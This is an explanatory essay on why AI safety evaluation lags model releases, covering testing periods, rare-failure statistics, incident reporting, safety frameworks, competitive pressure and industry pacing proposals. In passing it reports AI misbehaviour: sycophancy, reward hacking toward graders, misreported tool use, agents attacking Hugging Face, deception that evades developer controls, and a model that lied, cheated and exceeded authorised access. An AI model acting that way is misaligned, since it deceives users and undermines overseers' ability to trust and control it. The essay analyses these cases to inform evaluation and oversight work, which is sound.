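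The main objection to testing earlier is that an unfinished model differs from the final one. Post-training can add abilities, teach a model to refuse harmful requests or change how it behaves when its input looks like a test. Apollo Research mentions earlier work with OpenAI in which models increasingly put satisfying a grader ahead of following users' requests as reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful results) went on. A reassuring result from early in that process could be out of date a month later.

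That is a good reason not to approve a release based on an early checkpoint, but a much weaker reason to skip early testing, because an unfinished model can do damage too. Early tests help developers decide whether training can safely continue and what access the model should have. METR is taking roughly this approach in its new project at OpenAI, where it has access to checkpoints and monitoring records from one large training run.

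### Waiting before internal use

A waiting period would give evaluators time to test a model before the developer's own staff start relying on it. A November 2026 proposal would make developers wait 10 days before internal use, rising to as many as 90.

Ten days is enough for automated tests and a quick look at a model's behaviour. It is less than the four weeks given as appropriate for most evaluation methods in European guidance, and METR's brief assessment of Mythos 5.1 took ten business days. Ninety days would allow careful elicitation and some laboratory trials. But Anthropic released a model every 25 days on average in 2026, so evaluators could have to test three or four of its models at once.

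A long wait would also hold the developer back. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, a company that waits 90 days will be using models that can handle tasks only about 57% as long as its newest model can. With a 10-day wait, the figure is about 94%. Developers are therefore much more likely to accept the shorter period, particularly if their competitors don't have to wait.

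A waiting period would not have prevented the July attack either, and might even have led to more such tests, because the agents were taking part in a test, not doing OpenAI's everyday work. Waiting periods help only if the developer keeps the model properly contained in the meantime. They also can't reveal faults that appear only in real work, like those OpenAI found in its long-running model. A short wait followed by limited, closely monitored use would probably catch more faults than a long wait followed by unrestricted use.

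*Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying a model's public release unless the developer also delays development and internal use. Otherwise the company can keep using the model to build its successor while the public and most outside researchers have no access to it. For example, Anthropic kept Mythos from the public for more than four months. This protected people from attackers who might have misused the model, but it did not reduce the risks of using it inside the company.

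Delay can also slow safety work, because safety researchers use new models to write tests, search transcripts and look for flaws in other systems. They can still study a new model's behaviour in isolation during the waiting period. For help with their research, they could keep using the previous model, which would be a modest loss with a 10-day wait and a substantial one with a 90-day wait.

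## Why does evaluation after release fall behind too?

Early tests and embedded evaluators can find many problems before release, but some failures appear only when millions of people use a model. Customers give it tasks no tester thought of, connect it to new tools and keep trying after it refuses. Some harms also take months to develop. Post-deployment evaluation, the testing and monitoring of a model after release, can catch such problems, but it also lags because developers keep changing their products and outsiders see little of how people use them.

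### Rare failures

If a model fails with probability p, and the tests are independent, the chance of no failures in n tests is

(1 − p)^n

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n clean tests, evaluators can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the rate could still be 1 in 3,300, which would mean about 300,000 failures in a billion conversations. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports that people send language models billions of queries a day.

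Showing that a failure happens less than once in 10 million attempts would take about 30 million tests without a failure. At $10 each, the price of UK AISI's long hacking attempts, those tests would cost $300 million.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Suppose the 10,000 tests consist of 100 scenarios with 100 attempts at each. If the model's behaviour depends mainly on the scenario, the evaluators learn little more than they would from 100 independent tests, so the upper limit is closer to 3% than to 0.03%.

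Real conversations aren't independent of one another. Someone who finds a prompt that gets past a safeguard will use it again and may post it online, so a failure that occurred once in a million conversations can become common within days.

Angell and colleagues show that testing a model only a few times on each request can miss many harmful answers. They put 313 harmful requests to five small models that anyone can download. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%. Innocuous changes in wording could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

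### Forecasts from small samples

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to estimate rare failures without running millions of tests. A query can have a small chance of producing a bad answer even if evaluators have seen only good ones. The researchers estimate this chance for each query in a small sample, fit a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale, and extend the line to predict the chance for the worst query in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

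A tenfold error is large, but such a forecast is more useful than a test that finds no failures and makes no forecast. The method's main weaknesses are that it relies on only ten values and assumes the sample resembles real use. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes checks for a related kind of extrapolation, such as testing whether the estimate stays stable when researchers change the cut-off for an extreme result.

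Angell and colleagues instead alter the model's activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, they count that answer as a thousandth of a failure. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple repetition, but evaluators need access to the model's internals, which developers of closed models rarely give.

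*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only ordinary access to a model. The researchers estimated how often models produce extremely long replies, using as few as 200 evaluations. Their prompts are artificial, so they warn against treating the results as rates in real use.

*PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for generating realistic examples of rare misbehaviour. No earlier training method beat the simple baseline of collecting real examples through repeated sampling and training the model on them. Collecting those examples is the main difficulty when the behaviour is very rare.

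OpenAI's method of replaying past conversations with a new model comes closer to real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares the method's predictions of how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates in its real conversations. Overall, the predictions were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they were more accurate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

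The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers can reduce. The problem of sample size is harder to fix. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

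### Harms that take months

Some harms develop over many conversations. A person may gradually become dependent on a chatbot, or lose a skill by relying on it, even if each reply looks acceptable. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that tests of individual replies before release cannot detect such harms, even in principle. It also argues that most evaluations implicitly assume the user is a typical adult, and so miss risks to children and to older people whose judgement has declined.

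Stanford University's AI Index recorded 149 harmful AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Williams and Scurrell consider these figures severe underestimates. Some of the increase may come from wider use and better recording, so the figures don't show that AI became more dangerous per conversation.

To study harms that develop slowly, researchers have to follow the same people for months, and the model may be withdrawn before they finish. GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, and OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026. A six-month study started at release would have continued for about two months after the model was removed. The results could still be useful if later models behaved similarly, but researchers would need to check that they did.

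### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

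OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several changes combined in the update, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they seem to have weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy under control.

The model generally did well on automated tests of its behaviour, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. But OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, although its rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. The company released the update because of the positive results and later called this "the wrong call".

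The user trial measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like flattery. The problem was common rather than rare, so more tests of the same kind would not have helped.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let behavioural problems block a launch. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, because it had concluded that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Six weeks later, it withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. Monitoring worked in that case, but both problems were frequent enough to show up within days.

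### Changes after testing

OpenAI now announces many small changes. Its *Model Release Notes* include a March 2026 update that reduced teaser-style phrases in GPT-5.3 Instant's replies and a May update that made GPT-5.5 Instant sound more natural. Neither entry gives safety results. OpenAI may have tested the updates without publishing the results, but outsiders can't tell whether earlier evaluations still apply. Sam Altman wrote that a similar update in February was "Not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*.

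Google has documented a clearer case of releasing an update without a full new evaluation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), the model card for an improved version of Gemini 3.5 Flash, describes new tests of content safety and cybersecurity. For the other severe risks in its safety framework, Google relied mainly on results for an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, after judging that the new model had no meaningful new abilities in those areas.

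Anthropic takes a similar shortcut with models that are generally weaker than ones it has already tested. But Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 63.9% on a test of machine-learning engineering, compared with 42.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a test of long software tasks, Flash scored 49% and Pro scored 12%. The older model's results are therefore weak evidence about whether the new one could help automate AI research. In 2025 a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". A critic warned that specialised versions can behave very differently from the model they come from.

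A change of settings can also affect test results. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on problems in its "Extended" mode, and did not correct this until 4 February. Anyone who tested that mode in between would have measured a weaker system than the one OpenAI intended to offer.

New software can also make a model more capable without changing the model itself. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post from March 2026, describes how two researchers accidentally spent $6,000 running a biology test on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the standard version. Pro did considerably better, and the mistake led them to look into GPT-5.4 Pro's missing system card. They later added that Pro was probably the standard model with a scaffold that used extra computing power.

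OpenAI had given a similar explanation for o3-pro, referring readers to o3's safety tests because the underlying model was the same. But for GPT-5, it tested the biological abilities of the Pro version, since extra computing can improve performance. That is the better practice, because someone misusing the system benefits from any improvement, whether or not it comes from the underlying model.

Memory creates another difference between tests and real use. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse. Tests that start each conversation without that memory would miss this.

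In continual learning, a model's weights change as people use it, whereas memory only gives the model extra text to read. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from users' reactions. Many people who object to its refusals have legitimate reasons, so it may gradually learn to refuse less, even though nobody set out to weaken its safeguards. Evaluators could keep testing it, but it might learn from the tests how to pass them. As of January 2026, frontier models did not yet learn this way at scale.

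Outsiders may not know which model is answering them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that in June 2026 Anthropic quietly downgraded certain requests made to its most capable model, then agreed after criticism to tell users when it did so.

Because of changes like these, Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and treat it as out of date when those assumptions no longer hold. This would help readers recognise outdated results, but someone would still have to run the new tests.

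### Who can see real use

Developers can study real conversations on a scale that outsiders can't. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. Researchers at OpenAI acknowledged in June 2026 that outside evaluators generally can't see such evidence because users' conversations are private.

Privacy is a good reason for caution about sharing chat logs. People tell chatbots about their health, their families and their work, and removing a name doesn't always hide who wrote a message. Developers also have their own reasons for caution, because logs can reveal trade secrets, such as how safeguards work, and evidence of harm could help someone sue the company.

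Even developers see only part of what their models do after release. OpenAI's forecasts for ChatGPT left out business customers, coding tools and software that other companies had built on its models. The same study also simulated about 120,000 coding sessions, but these came from OpenAI's own employees, so the results may not generalize well to agents that work inside other companies.

Outsiders can use the older, public WildChat conversations instead, but with less accuracy. OpenAI's estimates of misbehaviour rates were wrong by an average factor of 1.75 with recent private data and 2.44 with WildChat. WildChat is still accurate enough to help distinguish common problems from uncommon ones. A better arrangement would be to let outside evaluators run their own graders on recent conversations inside the developer's systems and publish only the totals.

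Developers publish some evidence of misuse. Bengio and colleagues cite AI companies' security analyses as evidence that criminals and groups associated with governments use AI in cyberattacks. Such reports help other companies recognise an attacker's methods, but they can't show how common misuse is because they cover only what a company detected and decided to disclose.

### Incident reports

New rules require developers to report some of the most serious failures to authorities. The main ones are the EU's code of practice, which developers choose to sign, and SB 53, a California law on frontier AI.

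| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU code | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
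| SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |

The law firm Fisher Phillips and the security company ObjectSecurity describe California's deadlines for reporting incidents. Both sets of rules count the time from when the developer learns of the incident, so a developer with poor monitoring may report an incident long after it happened without missing a deadline. OpenAI, for instance, took at least a week to discover that its agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

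SB 53 also sets a high threshold for critical incidents. According to the National Law Review, these include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception by a model that gets around its developer's controls and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Neither description fits the GPT-4o update. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known deaths or injuries, so under these two descriptions it would count only if the agents' deception had materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

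The public will learn little from these reports at first. In California, companies send them to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which can share them with legislators and the governor but not with people who file public-records requests. Even the officials' version may leave out trade secrets, according to LAist. Reports under the EU code also go to authorities instead of the public.

California's first annual summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, and the state's official listing, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows none filed so far. The summary will be anonymous, so readers won't learn which models were involved (Johnson, 2025), though it may show what kinds of incidents are happening. Because the summaries are annual, an incident in early January could remain unpublished for almost a year, during which Anthropic would release about 14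 more models at its 2026 pace.

### Open-weight models

A developer can repair or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the developer can't make people delete their copies. It also has no logs of how people use the model on their own computers.

People can also change their copies. Further training can weaken a model's safeguards, and so could a technique that Angell and colleagues used to measure rare failures, which requires no further training. They compared a model's activations on safe and unsafe examples, then used the difference to make harmful answers more likely. Filters that a developer runs outside a closed model, such as OpenAI's checks for requests about weapons, do not come with the weights.

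Evaluators therefore need to test an open-weight model before release in the most dangerous form they can reasonably produce, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. If someone later invents a better scaffold or training method, a closed model's developer can add safeguards or limit access, but an open-weight model's developer can only publish a safer version and hope people switch to it.

Open weights do help outside evaluators, who can examine the model's internals without anyone's permission, publish what they find and repeat a test years later on exactly the same version. If evaluators discover a dangerous flaw, hosting companies can stop offering the model and the developer can fix the flaw in its next one, but the copies people have already downloaded will still have it.

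## Why do developers release before evaluation is finished?

A developer sets its own release dates, so it can usually wait if testing is unfinished. But a delay hurts the developer, while much of the harm from a faulty model falls on other people. Waiting hurts the developer even more when a rival may release first.

### The price of another week

Another week of testing pays for the developer if

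sH > C

where H is the average harm the extra testing would prevent, s is the share of that harm the developer would bear, and C is the revenue and market position it would lose by waiting.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an extra week of evaluation has a 2% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise do $10 billion of damage. The week then prevents an expected $200 million of damage. If the developer would bear 10% of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, the week is worth $20 million to it. Without a close rival, the delay might cost the developer only $5 million, because most customers will buy the model a week later, so it waits.

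Now suppose a rival is about to release a similar model. Some customers will switch and not come back, so the same one-week delay costs the developer $50 million. Waiting would prevent $200 million in harm, but the developer releases anyway, because waiting would save it money only if it bore more than 25% of that harm.

How much of the cost of a fault falls on the developer depends on the kind of fault. If an AI agent deletes customers' files, the customers will notice and complain. If a model helps someone plan an attack, the victims may never find out which model it was. And a company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $10 trillion of damage, so it bears only a small share of the cost of the worst accidents. A developer that follows its own interests will therefore test more carefully for faults that annoy customers than for rare catastrophes.

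Developers also have less reason to wait when the tests are poor. If evaluators have only saturated tests, an extra week might give them a 0.1% chance of finding the fault. H falls to $10 million, and the developer would release even if it had to pay for all the damage. Anthropic (2026) described a real difficulty of this kind. A long laboratory trial on biological risk that it had supported gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

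### Two developers

With two developers, A and B, each one's best choice may depend on what the other does. The table shows each developer's gain or loss in millions of dollars, using the same invented numbers and the added assumption that a developer that releases alone wins customers worth $40 million. After subtracting its $20 million share of the expected harm, that developer gains $20 million.

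| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A −5, B −5 | A −50, B +20 |
| A releases | A +20, B −50 | A −20, B −20 |

A does better by releasing, whatever B does. If B waits, A gains $20 million by releasing and loses $5 million by waiting. If B releases, A loses $20 million by releasing and $50 million by waiting. B faces the same choice, so both release and lose $20 million each, though they would have lost only $5 million each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

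Developers have more reason to wait if they must pay for more of the harm. If each pays for 24% of it, each prefers to wait when the other waits and to release when the other releases. Both would then wait if they promised to and believed each other. Above 25%, each waits whatever the other does.

Repeated releases also make an agreement to wait easier to keep. A developer that breaks the agreement is $25 million better off on that release than if it had kept it. If its rival then stops waiting too, the developer is $15 million worse off on each later release, so two more releases wipe out the gain. But the rival has to notice that the developer cut its testing short, and developers seldom publish how long testing lasted. Agreements are also harder to keep among five developers than between two.

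### What safety frameworks promise

A developer could escape some of this pressure by making commitments before the competition starts. Safety frameworks, the policies in which developers state which risks they test for and how they respond to them, look like such commitments but leave most decisions about outside testing to the developer.

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires automated tests for every model it covers. Slower work, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies, takes place if an internal Safety Advisory Group requests it. Outside evaluators test a model's dangerous capabilities if OpenAI decides that the release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach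 to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company built its automated tests to "keep up with this faster cadence" of model improvements. Automation is sensible here, but it fits the testing to the release schedule. The framework also covers incremental updates only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", and it can be hard to know whether an update does that without testing it.

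Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls for a Risk Report every three to six months, including evaluations by outside parties "as appropriate". At its 2026 pace, Anthropic makes about four to seven releases between reports, though a model significantly more capable than earlier ones needs a separate analysis when it is released.

Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from its board, asks for one. Otherwise it needs one only if the report covers a model above the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic told investors in November that it might soon reach that threshold. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information. But Anthropic asks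 for their comments within 30 days of sending them the report, and its executives can approve the report before then. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before its board considers the report.

More frequent testing isn't always better. In October 2024 Anthropic changed its policy to allow up to six months of improvements to a model between comprehensive assessments, instead of three. It had found that the shorter interval made teams spend their time running evaluations instead of making them more thorough or improving their methods.

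Vague wording is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the weakness is a choice. The scores measure what companies promise, which may be more or less than what they do. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger criticism stated in its title.

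### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI's framework also allows for the possibility that a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then reduce its own safeguards in that area, because they would do less to protect the public if people could get the same help elsewhere. It would first have to confirm rigorously that the rival had done this, and then meet three conditions:

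- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges it
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to show this

Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. OpenAI's third condition partly addresses this. If every developer had to keep stronger safeguards than the least careful one, none could start a decline by adopting weaker safeguards than the rest. But the least careful developer may have no such rule, and the others could weaken their safeguards as it does while staying slightly safer. The condition covers safeguards and does not mention shorter testing, though a developer that needs only weaker safeguards may also need less time to test them.

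### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which required a temporary pause in training if "our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply" with safety procedures. Anthropic replaced this commitment with plans it expects to carry out regardless of what its competitors do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow alone.

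In its current policy, Anthropic gives much the same reason as in the two-developer example, and calls the situation a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

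Anthropic had other reasons. Because it was uncertain about biological risk, it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. It also expected that no single company could achieve some of the strongest protections, such as security against the most capable state hackers.

Under the new policy, the developer still promises to delay in some circumstances. An appendix lists three situations, the first two of which apply to models above the threshold for automated AI research.

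| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay as needed to make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| All relevant competitors have strong safety measures | Delay as needed to match or exceed them |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

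A promise to wait if everyone else is careful is useful in the two-developer example when each developer prefers to do what the other does. But Anthropic's promise depends on strong evidence about every relevant competitor, which is hard to get. Anthropic has not promised to delay if even one of them is close behind with weak protections, which is when a binding promise would disadvantage it most. It says it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases. If the comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report.

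Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any developer's safety promises worthless. Anthropic changed its promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind, and it acknowledges that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". This gives rivals less reason to rely on its next promise, though Anthropic could fairly answer that a promise it would probably break later gives people false confidence.

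The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four companies had made their pledges depend on what competitors do.

### OpenAI's delays in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on a model while its main rival carried on, so the two-developer example doesn't fully explain how leading developers behave. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the highest cybersecurity risk level in its framework, and it then paused some work on the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

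On 18 August OpenAI announced a further pause, which covered its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Four days earlier Anthropic had said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this could put the two companies on different release schedules while both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

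One likely reason for the pause is that continuing had become riskier for OpenAI. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face the month before, so another accident would have damaged its reputation more than a first one. Several senior safety staff had also recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have gone without a pause. When staff threaten to leave over unsafe decisions, a developer has more to lose by making them, even if nobody can sue it.

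OpenAI delayed Astra only briefly, however, and released it on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning, with stronger protections and a Critical rating. The 2025 framework allows OpenAI to release a model with this rating if the safeguards are sufficient. But OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level, and it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August.

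In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, giving up a model that was due in October and that it expected to be a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether it stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately.

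This is good evidence that a bad test result can stop a release the developer wants, even when no law requires it. It is weaker evidence about harder cases. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it still had a new flagship model to sell. Customers would also have noticed the faults and blamed OpenAI. A developer might decide differently if it were behind its rivals and the danger were a small chance of catastrophe.

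Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but said that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem. Gray Swan found that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, rarely cheated. This is encouraging on this point because OpenAI did not run those tests, though the model may have recognised them.

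### Three dismissals

Staff can push for more testing only if they feel safe doing so. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes the two sides' differing accounts.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust. It did not give more specific reasons.

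Korbak says he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He says that talking to METR was his job and that he was given no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also say they fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

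It is unclear from the public evidence who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a rule about sensitive information while doing useful safety work. OpenAI also did not cut METR off, and the following month it named METR as one of its embedded assessors. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, other employees may now tell outside evaluators less than they could. Clear written rules on what staff may share with evaluators would reduce that risk and still protect secrets.

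### The case for releasing early

Releasing a model before every test is finished is sometimes the right decision. Real use reveals faults that tests miss, as it did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and no amount of testing can provide certainty. These reasons support a limited release more strongly than a full one. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a release to one per cent of them would have reached five million people, enough to reveal any common fault. A limited release is less useful for finding determined attackers, because they may not be among the people with access.

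Delay also keeps benefits from users. In the earlier example, an extra week of testing prevented $200 million of expected harm. Waiting is therefore better for society only if people would gain less than $200 million from having the new model a week sooner. That gain counts just the improvement over the models people already have, which may be small when the last one came out a few weeks before.

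Early release could have large benefits in cybersecurity, where defenders can use a new model to find and fix flaws before attackers do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that the need for defensive systems was the strongest argument he saw for continuing to train much smarter models quickly (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). But developers can give defenders access first, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, and continue testing before wider release.

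Anthropic's argument that one developer's restraint may not slow the others is strongest for long pauses. A developer that stopped for a year could lose its customers, its researchers and its influence over the industry. An extra week or two of testing risks much less. If researchers keep building the next model meanwhile, each release comes a week or two later, but the delays don't accumulate. Anthropic remained one of the leading developers despite its long delay in releasing Mythos to the public, though it used the model internally and gave some partners access during that time.

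### Agreeing to slow down

If competition discourages developers from waiting, they could try to wait together. Pachocki called for this in September. He wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He also wanted companies' safety frameworks to become mandatory, enforced by outside auditors and governments.

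Axios reported that the leading companies had already signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing means delaying for as long as it takes to meet reasonable safety standards. In a later policy statement, OpenAI promised to work with other developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support".

Most of these statements are not binding. The Future of Life Institute found in July that every call for a pause by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind depended on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms they could all verify. None of the companies had promised to pause first. The proposals also did not define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. The conditions make sense for a company that fears losing ground, but they also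 let it support a pause that it doesn't expect to happen.

OpenAI made a more specific proposal on 30 November. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They proposed measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better predictions. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and raising that probability to one in eight lowers its perplexity to 8.

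Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that the measure would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. This training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a developer could stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous.

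Kaplan's objections are serious, because an agreement works only if each side can tell whether the other is keeping it. Better tests of ability might help, but they would eventually stop being useful too. A minimum testing period would be easier to check, since the release date is public and outside evaluators could confirm when they first got access.

Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to delay their products can look like a cartel to customers. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about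 safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

The lawsuit's claim is unproven, and similar public statements by several executives are weak evidence of a secret deal. But the risk of a lawsuit may discourage companies from discussing anything as specific as release dates. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this for its *AI & Antitrust*, and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

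Guidance could distinguish sharing test methods or warnings from agreeing on when to release products, since sharing them leaves each company free to compete. A minimum testing period falls between the two. It would probably be easier to defend if an independent standards body set it and each developer adopted it separately. Even then, a developer could spend the whole period running weak tests.

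## What can governments require, and why do they not require more?

A law can make all competing developers wait before releasing a model, which they struggle to arrange by agreement. The European Union and three American states have passed laws on frontier models, and in 2026 the US government set up its own pre-release reviews. None of these laws or reviews requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a model.

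### What the law demands before release

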